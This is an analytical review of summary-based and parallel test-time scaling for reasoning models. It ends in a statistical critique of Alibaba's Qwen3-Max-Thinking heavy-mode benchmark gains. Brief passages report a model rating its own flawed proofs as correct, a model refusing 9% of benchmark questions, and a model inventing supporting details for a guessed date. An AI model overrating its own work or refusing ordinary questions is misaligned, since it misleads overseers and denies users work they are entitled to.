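Parallel-Distill-Refine, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere published in October 2025, is the most detailed account of a loop built on summaries. After each round of parallel drafts, the system removes the reasoning, and the model distils the finished solutions into a summary of limited length. Each summary replaces the previous one, so an old mistake remains only if a new draft repeats it. The prompt also includes the instruction to "treat the summary as unverified".

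Madaan and colleagues compared the method with one long chain of reasoning and with sequential refinement, in which the model repeatedly improves a single solution. They limited the chain of calls leading to the answer to about 49,000 tokens and averaged scores over 16 runs. OpenAI's o3-mini scored as follows.

| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One long chain | 76.9 | 73.5 |
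| Sequential refinement | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| Parallel-Distill-Refine | 86.7 | 82.9 |

The comparison holds delay roughly equal, but not computation. The 49,000 tokens exclude parallel drafts outside the main chain, so Parallel-Distill-Refine used many more in total.

Parallel-Distill-Refine's advantage could disappear when both methods used the same total number of tokens. With 442,000 tokens on AIME 2024, it scored 90.6 per cent and sequential refinement, run for 17 rounds, scored 90.4, so the only clear benefit was the shorter delay described in the previous section. The 90.6 matches the result for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when each attempt received two selected solutions, so the comparison may not have tested written summaries. Across the settings tested, sequential refinement made the best use of total tokens with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Parallel-Distill-Refine did so with o3-mini.

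#### Building the summary

The previous section compared a summary with the two drafts the model graded highest. The next table adds two other options and shows AIME 2025 scores with up to 24,576 tokens of thinking per call.

| What the next round reads | o3-mini (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of all the drafts | 83.5 | 87.7 |
| The best two drafts, chosen separately for each attempt | 77.9 | 85.0 |
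| The same best two drafts for every attempt | 75.4 | 85.4 |
| Two drafts chosen at random | 72.1 | 79.6 |

When the drafts passed on were chosen at random, o3-mini did about as well as it did with one long chain, so the extra rounds didn't help unless the drafts were chosen with some judgement. The choice mattered much less on AIME 2024.

#### Only wrong or only right drafts

Madaan and colleagues then used the answer key to choose which drafts went forward. When they passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy fell sharply on both contests. It fell much further for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they attribute to o3-mini's weaker ability to check solutions. When they passed on only right drafts, accuracy rose above the level for random drafts. The loop's resistance to wrong drafts can therefore depend on the model, and Alibaba has published nothing about how well Qwen3-Max-Thinking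 resists them.

A closer look at four AIME 2024 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually missed shows both the promise and the danger. With 32 drafts in the first round, the results over 16 runs were:

| Question | Correct first drafts | Runs ending correctly, smaller budget | Runs ending correctly, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 32 | 7 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 0 of 32 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
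| 3 | 3 of 32 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

On the first question, the correct answer appeared in under a tenth of the drafts, but the loop made it the final answer in most runs. A vote would do this only if the wrong drafts were split among many different answers. On the third question, the same number of correct drafts helped much less. On the second, the researchers suspect "summary drift", where the summary gives too much weight to a wrong pattern and later rounds reinforce it, but the change was only one run in 16 and could also be chance.

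#### Training a model for the loop

Training a model for the loop improved its results further. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already undergone ordinary reinforcement learning, and trained it on a mixture of long chains and single rounds of the loop, with four drafts per round. Its score with Parallel-Distill-Refine rose from 75.8 to 80.8 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 65.8 to 70.4 per cent on AIME 2025. Its score with one long chain also rose, by 2.5 and 1.7 points, so part of the gain probably came from extra training in general.

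### What changed after 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models became less accurate when they reviewed their answers and tried again without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the answer key to stop the model from changing correct answers.

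That result is now dated, because developers have since trained models to check their work. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training cut the share of right answers that a model changed to wrong ones on a second attempt from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent. The share of wrong answers that it fixed rose from 9.5 to 14.5 per cent, and the trained model scored 4.4 percentage points higher on its second attempt than on its first.

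Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found the same weakness in long proofs. When they asked their model to write and judge a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the model with rewards for both good proofs and honest assessments of them. Afterwards, its proofs improved over up to eight sequential attempts, and the proofs it rated highest were better than average.

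In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a loop even closer to Alibaba's. The model reasons, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the reasoning and starts again from the summary. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 40 per cent on the November 2025 HMMT contest with a budget of 16,000 tokens and nearly 70 per cent with 512,000. In a test before this training, rounds based on summaries made better use of tokens than rounds in which the model verified or refined its previous solution. The model makes only one attempt per round, so it has no others to compare when it writes the summary, but errors evidently didn't build up fast enough to cancel the gains.

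### Why strong models have more to lose

A model that is usually right has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this in a formula. Let a be the accuracy before revision, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s.

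Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 87.4 per cent on GPQA without heavy mode. If a further round corrected 20 per cent of its wrong answers, the score would rise by 2.5 points, but changing 2.9 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain.

Real models often fail this test. Zhang covered 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations. Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35 per cent of its errors on a reading test and changed only 5.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. In these tests, a model reconsiders one answer, whereas Alibaba's notes could draw on several attempts that contradict one another. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) argues that ordinary self-correction lacks this kind of contradiction. A model that rereads its own answer receives no new information, so it behaves much as if it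 were generating the answer again.

Revision works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logical formulas, where a model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition. Checking a solution only requires substituting the values. A second pass changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1 per cent of problems for any model, and it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 97 to 100 per cent. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its answers to 10.6 per cent of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3 per cent, so its score rose by only 1.2 points.

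### Repeated reflection soon levels off

In *Think Twice*, each round receives only the question, the previous answer without its reasoning, and a request to answer again. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, improved steadily over four rounds.

| Round | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 13,566 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 9,608 |
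| 3 | 82.8 | 67.5 | 65.2 | 8,630 |
| 4 | 83.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 8,655 |

The gains are real but small, and the paper doesn't compare them with a vote among four independent answers. The researchers also tried to reduce error carry-over by fine-tuning another model on about 100,000 examples in which repeated rounds had eventually reached a correct answer. The model's second-round average fell from 74.2 to 73.5 per cent. This fine-tuning showed the model successful corrections, which was evidently not enough here, while the reinforcement learning described above rewarded models for their own results.

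In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of using more computation: a longer context for each attempt, a larger batch of parallel attempts, and more turns of reflection. Each helped at first and then levelled off. They also combined the three methods, using three turns of five attempts each. After each turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the best solution and passed it on with a randomly chosen weaker one. Human experts graded the answers to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with five trials per problem.

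| Method | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.7 |
| Vote over 15 attempts | 48.0 |
| Turns of reflection on one solution | 53.3 |
| Three turns of five, model chooses | 60.0 |
| Three turns of five, human expert chooses | 70.0 |

The vote covers only five of the six problems, because the other asked for a proof and had no answer to count. On those five, the vote solved 12 of 25 trials, reflection 14 and the combined method 16. Most of the combined method's lead over the vote came from problem 3, where the model's most common answer was wrong. The vote solved that problem in one trial of five and the combined method in four, so reviewing the reasoning can correct a common mistake as well as spread one.

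More turns eventually stopped helping and sometimes lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues think one wrong choice can carry through every later turn. Five attempts per turn also worked better than eight, perhaps because picking the best from a larger group was harder for the model. This is another reason for Alibaba to limit N, though the test used only three problems.

### When the model lacks a fact

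Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without search. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 2.5's accuracy improved at first as its reasoning budget grew, mainly because the smallest budgets had cut its reasoning short.

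For several models, longer thinking led to more false answers. On the SimpleQA benchmark, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points. In 95 per cent of the new errors, the model had declined to answer when it thought for less time. In one example, it started with "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date. Distilled notes could make this worse if they kept the date and dropped the "maybe".

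Zhao, Hooi and Ng explain the limit with an argument from information theory. If a fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, doesn't follow from the question or from general patterns, the model's only information about it is in its weights. Further reasoning processes that information but can't add to it. The argument covers any number of rounds and any kind of notes. More rounds could still bring some improvement, because a model may know a fact and fail to recall it on the first attempt. The argument also doesn't apply when the model can search the web, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking can with its tools, although Alibaba doesn't say whether heavy mode uses them.

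### Running code

An outside check is the most dependable remedy, because its result doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. Yu and colleagues compared ways of choosing the best of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs for problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The total score was 93.4 points when they relied on the model's choices and 184.7 when they used the official tests to choose. The higher score is the most that perfect checking could achieve with those programs, and a real user doesn't have the official tests. Tests that the model writes itself will catch fewer errors.

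Repairing a failed program also works without notes from other attempts. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repeated repair raised four models' scores on 50 LiveCodeBench problems by 2 to 16 points, or one to eight more problems solved. But starting again might have produced some of these gains too.

*DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design algorithms that split up large optimisation problems, compares retrying after reflection with starting afresh. In 119 cases the first attempt failed an automatic check. Retrying once after reflecting on the failure solved 94 of them, while one fresh attempt solved 67. After ten attempts, reflection's lead had shrunk to seven cases out of 972. Reflection helped most when the check identified the defect. GPT-6 Luna mostly received feedback that its result missed the target, and within three attempts it solved 75 of 81 problems with reflection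 and 76 without.

A lesson drawn from a failure may add little even when tests are available. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) compared models retrying Python bug repairs with no memory, the transcript of their earlier attempt, or a lesson distilled from it. Among the stronger model's retries that edited the right file, 56.1 per cent passed the tests with no memory, 59.7 per cent with the transcript and 60.6 per cent with the lesson. These differences are too uncertain to show that either kind of memory helped, or that the lesson was better than the transcript.

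### Recording disagreements and open questions

In the prime-number example, the notes could have recorded that three attempts answered 39 and one answered 41, and that n = 40 needed checking. This would be true whichever answer was right, and the next round could settle the question by checking n = 40.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Parallel-Distill-Refine's summaries include contradictions and open subgoals, but no test left these out to measure their effect. Madaan and colleagues did test a version of sequential refinement in which the model first wrote down the flaws in its solution. On AIME 2025, this raised o3-mini's score from 73.1 to 77.9 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 78.8 to 79.2. The strongest version of the search in *DeepSeekMath-V2* also passes on reviews of a proof, with priority given to those that identify a problem.

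The wording of a note matters too. An example in *Reasoning Cache* asks for the smallest sum of distinct squares that together use each digit from 1 to 9 once. The summary describes 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784 as the only valid set "found". These squares add up to 855, but finding them doesn't rule out a smaller sum. A note that called 855 "the answer" would hide that possibility.

### Keeping some attempts free of notes

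An attempt made without the notes can't inherit their errors. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small programming models did better when they started afresh than when they saw their failed program. When they saw it, 33 to 68 per cent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when they didn't. The disadvantage was smaller for larger models, because their failed programs were better starting points. A model as large as Qwen3-Max-Thinking may therefore lose little from seeing its earlier work.

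Cheng and colleagues tried to get the same protection through training. They trained gpt-oss-20b to start over whenever it judged a draft wrong. On the hard AIME 2024 problems, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent, still below the 51.9 per cent it reached with no draft. Training also made the model worse at using correct drafts. Reserving a few attempts avoids this problem, since the others can still use the notes in full.

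### Voting across rounds

Counting the answers from every round keeps early solutions in play, including ones that later rounds lose, as happened in Test-time Recursive Thinking.

Such a vote would not have corrected the answer in the prime-number example. The first round gave three votes for 39 and one for 41, and the misled second round added four more for 41, so the wrong answer, 41, would have won by five to three. If two of the second round's four attempts had worked without notes and both had checked the largest values, 39 would have won by five to three. A vote across rounds therefore protects best against mistakes when some later attempts are independent of earlier ones.

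Shao and colleagues keep old solutions as candidates in another way. Their system starts with 64 proofs of a problem and has the model check each one 64 times. In every round it selects the 64 highest-scoring proofs from the whole pool and revises them. A good early proof stays in the pool even if its revisions are worse. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The system fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it used thousands of checks per problem, far more computation than a short loop with a limited N would use.

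## The reported benchmark gains

Five pairs of scores are Alibaba's only numerical evidence that reasoning in rounds beats parallel sampling. They come from four benchmarks, one of which appears twice:

- GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers subjects from mathematics to the humanities.
- HLE with tools uses the same questions but lets the model search the web and use other tools.
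- LiveCodeBench v6 asks for programs that solve contest problems, and marks them by running hidden tests.
- IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad mathematics problems with short answers.

| Benchmark | One standard run (%) | Parallel sampling (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 |
| HLE | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 |
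| HLE with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 |

Alibaba Cloud lists the standard scores in a table and gives the other two columns in its text as pairs joined by an arrow, such as "90.3 → 92.8". It doesn't label the figure before the arrow, but in the same sentence it compares the method with parallel sampling and aggregation, so that figure should be the score for that baseline. It can't be the score of an ordinary run, because it is 2.1 to 6.0 points above the standard score in every row. A later results table from Qwen gives the same standard scores for all five benchmarks.

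### Two gains in one comparison

Switching from a standard run to heavy mode would add 5.4 to 8.5 points. Part of that gain comes from making several attempts, which parallel sampling also does. The table separates this part from the new method's further gain. The last column divides that further gain by the baseline's error rate (2.5 ÷ 9.7 for GPQA).

| Benchmark | Gain from parallel sampling (points) | Further gain with the new method (points) | Share of remaining errors removed (%) |
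|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 26 |
| HLE | 3.9 | 2.4 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 28 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 5.6 | 2.0 | 19 |
| HLE with tools | 6.0 | 2.5 | 6 |

On every benchmark except LiveCodeBench, parallel sampling had already raised the score more than the new method did. On IMO-AnswerBench, the new method accounts for about a quarter of the total gain.

LiveCodeBench is also the benchmark where voting can't work by simply counting matching answers, so the baseline may have been weaker there. Self-written tests, which produced most of the coding gain in Test-time Recursive Thinking, may have helped the new method too.

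The gains are similar in points but differ widely as shares of the remaining errors. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, the new method removed more than a quarter of the errors left by parallel sampling. On HLE it removed about one in 25. Many HLE questions probably depend on facts that the model never learned. Mistakes in the answer key may also cause some right answers to be counted as errors.

### How many questions the gains represent

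Alibaba doesn't state how many questions it used, but other sources give the size of most of these tests. Alibaba reports a score of 92.4 for GPT-5.2 on "GPQA", which matches the GPQA Diamond score in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), so it almost certainly used the Diamond version. That version contains the 198 hardest GPQA questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. A gain of 2.5 points is therefore about five questions.

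According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems, 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. A difference of two percentage points in score therefore corresponds to eight problems.

HLE has 2,500 questions, some with images. Qwen3-Max-Thinking accepts only text, so Alibaba probably left those out. The 2.4-point gain therefore represents at most 60 questions.

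The size of LiveCodeBench v6 is harder to establish, because researchers use the name for three different sets:

- *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) uses 131 problems from February to April 2025, following the model card of a small Qwen3 model.
- *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses 175 problems from January to April 2025.
- *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes v6 as the whole collection of 1,055 problems since May 2023.

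The two scores Alibaba reports, 88.0 and 91.4 per cent, may indicate which set of problems it used. If each score comes from a single run, the set of 175 problems fits, with 154 and then 160 right answers, a gain of six. The set of 131 does not fit, because no whole number of right answers gives either score. The full collection also fits, but it has so many problems that almost any score would. If Alibaba averaged several runs, the scores can't show which set it used.

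The reported GPQA score of 90.3 per cent seems to be an average of several runs. A single run can't score 90.3 on the 198 questions, because 178 right answers give 89.9 and 179 give 90.4. An average can round to 90.3 only if it covers at least four runs.

### How large the uncertainty is

A difference of five questions could be due to chance. The standard error is the typical size of the differences that chance alone produces. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least about twice the standard error, because chance alone produces one that large only about 5 per cent of the time.

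Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons between more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. If a model scores p on a test of n questions, the standard error of the difference between it and a similar model is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For GPQA, with p = 0.903 and n = 198, this is 2.1 points. The table applies the rule to each row, using the parallel baseline's score as p.

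| Benchmark | Questions | Gain in questions | Standard error (points) | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| HLE | Up to 2,500 | Up to 60 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, smallest set | 131 | 4 or 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, middle set | 175 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, full collection | 1,055 | 36 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
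| HLE with tools | Up to 2,500 | Up to 63 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

By this estimate, the gains on GPQA and IMO-AnswerBench are too small to distinguish from chance, and so is the gain on LiveCodeBench unless Alibaba used the full collection. The two HLE gains pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and would still pass if removing the questions with images left only 2,000. HLE therefore gives the clearest statistical evidence that the method works, even though the method removed a smaller share of errors there than on the other benchmarks.

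### Why paired results and repeat runs matter

The rule of thumb may overstate the uncertainty here. It comes from comparisons between different models, whereas Alibaba compared two ways of running the same model, which will tend to fail on the same questions. Comparing the two methods question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends, would show whether it does.

Alibaba's published GPQA scores fit two cases in which the new method has the same net gain of five questions, but chance would produce the result much more often in one than in the other. In the first, the two methods differ on 17 questions, which is about what the rule of thumb implies, and the new method is right on 11 of them and the baseline on six. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 33 per cent of the time. In the second, the new method corrects five of the baseline's answers and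 spoils none. Chance would produce a result that one-sided only 6 per cent of the time.

A model's answer to the same question varies between runs, so a single run may score well by chance. Averaging several runs removes much of this variation, but only adding more questions can reduce the chance that the ones chosen happen to suit one method.

Wang found that variation between runs is usually the larger of the two sources of variation in paired comparisons, so repeating the test helps a great deal. For example, if a model gets half of the 164 questions right on HumanEval, a programming test, a difference between two scores has to reach 11 points to be significant when the scores are treated as results from separate exams. Pairing the questions lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeat runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

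GPQA Diamond is slightly larger than HumanEval, so a gain of 2.5 points could be detectable with both precautions. Alibaba appears to have averaged its GPQA results, which probably makes the true standard error smaller than 2.1 points. Both methods also combine several attempts, so their answers vary less than those from a single attempt. But Alibaba published no error bars or question-level results, so outsiders can't calculate the true standard error.

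### What five gains in the same direction add

If the two methods were equally good, each comparison would favour the new one about half the time. Five independent comparisons would all favour it 1 time in 32, or 3 per cent. But the two HLE rows use the same questions, so they aren't independent. Counting them as one comparison leaves four, which would all favour the new method 1 time in 16, or 6 per cent.

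Alibaba also chose which results to publish, giving heavy-mode scores for only five of the 19 benchmarks in its main table. Some omissions have an innocent explanation. On the February 2025 HMMT contest, for example, the model scored 98.0 per cent in standard mode, missing fewer than one of the 30 problems on average, so heavy mode had almost nothing to improve. But if Alibaba had made ten comparisons between equally good methods and published only the gains, it would have had a 62 per cent chance of finding at least five.

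The size of the gains is more informative than a count of their directions. A standard way to pool independent results is to add the ratios in the last column of the table above and divide by the square root of their number. For GPQA, HLE without tools, the middle LiveCodeBench set and IMO-AnswerBench, this gives 6.4 ÷ 2 = 3.2. Chance alone would produce a pooled result that far from zero about 1 time in 700. Selective publication would weaken this evidence, but it could explain the whole pattern only if there were many unpublished comparisons.

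The new method therefore probably did score higher than Alibaba's baseline, but error bars can't show whether the comparison was fair. The rounds could have used more tokens even if consumption was "roughly the same". Alibaba could also have adjusted the number of rounds, the prompts or the length of the notes based on results from these same benchmarks. This would favour the new method, because a plain vote has far fewer settings to adjust.

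### The comparison with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro

The most eye-catching number in the launch coverage was Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score of 58.3 on HLE with tools. 量子位 called it a new record, comparing it with 45.5 for GPT-5.2-Thinking and 45.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison used Qwen's heavy-mode score but its rivals' standard scores. VentureBeat used Qwen's standard score of 49.8, which reduces the lead to about four points.

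The rivals' standard scores involved a lot of computation. OpenAI, for example, ran GPT-5.2-Thinking at its highest reasoning effort. But OpenAI and Google also sold separate modes for hard questions, and both had published scores for those modes more than a month before Alibaba's announcement.

OpenAI's was GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost 12 times as much per token as GPT-5.2-Thinking. Google's was Gemini 3 Deep Think. Doshi (2025) writes in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* that it uses parallel reasoning to explore several hypotheses at once. This makes it closely similar to Alibaba's baseline. Doshi gives its HLE score, and Neowin's *Gemini 3 Deep Think mode delivers state of the art performance* gives its GPQA Diamond score. The table also includes the next version, which followed in February 2026 and is described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

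| Mode | Date of scores | GPQA Diamond (%) | HLE (%) | HLE with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, heavy mode | January 2026 | 92.8 | 36.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 93.2 | 36.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | December 2025 | 93.8 | 41.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | February 2026 | – | 48.4 | 53.4 |

Without tools, heavy mode was level with GPT-5.2 Pro on HLE and behind Gemini 3 Deep Think. On GPQA Diamond it was behind both by one or two questions. On HLE with tools, it led GPT-5.2 Pro by 8.3 points. Experience extraction accounts for only 2.5 points of that lead, since Qwen's parallel baseline scored 55.8, which was already 5.8 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro.

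The question sets may also differ. Google DeepMind lists 45.8 and 45.5 as scores on the full HLE, which includes questions with images that Qwen3-Max-Thinking can't process. Each company also used its own search tools. Such differences can shift a score by a few points in either direction. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rivals on text-only questions without tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4 per cent, compared with the 37.5 reported by Google, and GPT-5.2 scored 33.4, compared with the 34.5 reported by OpenAI.

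Alibaba Cloud made a more modest claim than the press did, writing that test-time scaling took the model past Gemini 3 Pro on "key reasoning benchmarks". Heavy mode scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro's standard run in four of the five comparisons, but lost on HLE without tools, 36.5 to 37.5. Qwen's standard run was already ahead on IMO-AnswerBench and HLE with tools, so heavy mode changed the order only on GPQA, by 92.8 to 91.9, and on LiveCodeBench, by 91.4 to 90.7. The GPQA lead is about two questions, and the LiveCodeBench lead is about one question on the middle LiveCodeBench set.

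### What independent testers measured

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) appeared three days after the launch. The company, which runs its own tests of AI models, measured Qwen at 26 per cent on HLE, about four points below Alibaba's 30.2. Different test conditions probably explain most of the gap, since the company's result for DeepSeek V3.2, 22 per cent, was also about three points below the figure in Alibaba's table. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, it measured Qwen at 71 per cent, almost the same as Alibaba's 70.9.

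Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, behind three other Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 (42), GLM-4.7 (42) and Kimi K2.5 (47). The analysis doesn't mention heavy mode, and this was probably a standard run. Qwen generated 86 million tokens over the whole index, about as many as Kimi K2.5 and roughly half as many as GLM-4.7, and several attempts per question would have taken far more.

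Vals AI, another testing company, published *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (2026) in early February. It includes a score of 84.85 per cent, with an uncertainty of 1.8 points, that appears to be for GPQA Diamond because it equals 168 right answers out of 198. The score is about 2.5 points below Alibaba's standard score, a gap as large as heavy mode's reported gain. Vals AI limited the model's output to 32,000 tokens, which may have cut off some of its longest reasoning. It also found that the model did worse than the earlier Qwen3-Max on two tests of programming agents.

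A small gap like this is normal. The research group Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on leading models from several companies and compared the results with the companies' own figures. Google reported 86.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8. Alibaba reported 71.1 for Qwen 3, and Epoch AI measured 70.7. The differences were within the uncertainty, which supports trusting a developer's standard GPQA score. But the standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a single rerun could hardly confirm or refute a gain of 2.5 points.

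These tests support the first column of Alibaba's scores, more or less. None of them measured heavy mode or the parallel baseline.

### Faults in the benchmarks

HLE has many errors in its answer key. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba had subject experts check all 2,500 questions. Several models also made eight attempts at each question to reveal suspicious disagreements. The experts confirmed 668 questions as correct, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the repairs changed only the explanation accompanying the answer, which doesn't affect a model's score.

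One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often proposals are accepted if the same model plays both roles. The answer key gave "less than 100 per cent of the time", on the grounds that different software routines on a graphics processor give slightly different numerical results. In theory the proposals are always accepted, so a model that reasoned correctly would have been marked wrong.

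Zhai and colleagues retested the models on the text-only questions, averaging five runs:

| Model | Original HLE (%) | HLE-Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 |

Every model scored higher on the corrected test, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking stayed behind Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Qwen's later table gives it a slightly lower score on the corrected test, 37.6. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score rose from 14.2 to 48.5 per cent. This increase and the overall rise of 8.2 points imply that such questions make up about a quarter of the test.

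Errors in the answer key affect both the parallel baseline and the new method, so they don't explain why the new method scored higher. They more likely reduce the measured difference. If neither method gained marks on the faulty quarter of the questions, the new method's 2.4-point lead came entirely from the other three-quarters, where its lead would be about 3.2 points. Alibaba could check this by running both methods on HLE-Verified, but it has published only standard scores for that benchmark.

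LiveCodeBench has a different weakness, which is that the model may have seen some of the solutions in training. The benchmark dates every problem so that testers can avoid this by choosing ones published after a model's training, but even the newest problems in v6 are from April 2025, nine months before this model's release. If the model did see some of the solutions, all three of its scores would be too high and extra rounds would have less room to help.

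### Leading models in late 2026

Newer models have since beaten the scores heavy mode achieved without tools on at least two of these tests. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis's GPQA Diamond ranking with 96.3 per cent. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53 per cent on HLE in Artificial Analysis's test, even though it refused to answer 9 per cent of the questions. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 26 per cent in the same company's test in January.

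LiveCodeBench no longer separates the best models well. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5.1 in first place with 90.5 per cent on 1 September, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because scores have levelled off. Heavy mode's 91.4 isn't comparable with Vals AI's scores. Vals AI uses the collection of more than 1,000 problems, and it measured Gemini 3 Pro at 86.4 per cent, whereas Alibaba's table gives the same model 90.7.

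A new comparison between notes and parallel sampling would therefore need harder tests. A model that scores 96.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond misses about seven questions. A method that removed a quarter of those errors, the reduction Alibaba reports for its own method, would correct fewer than two.
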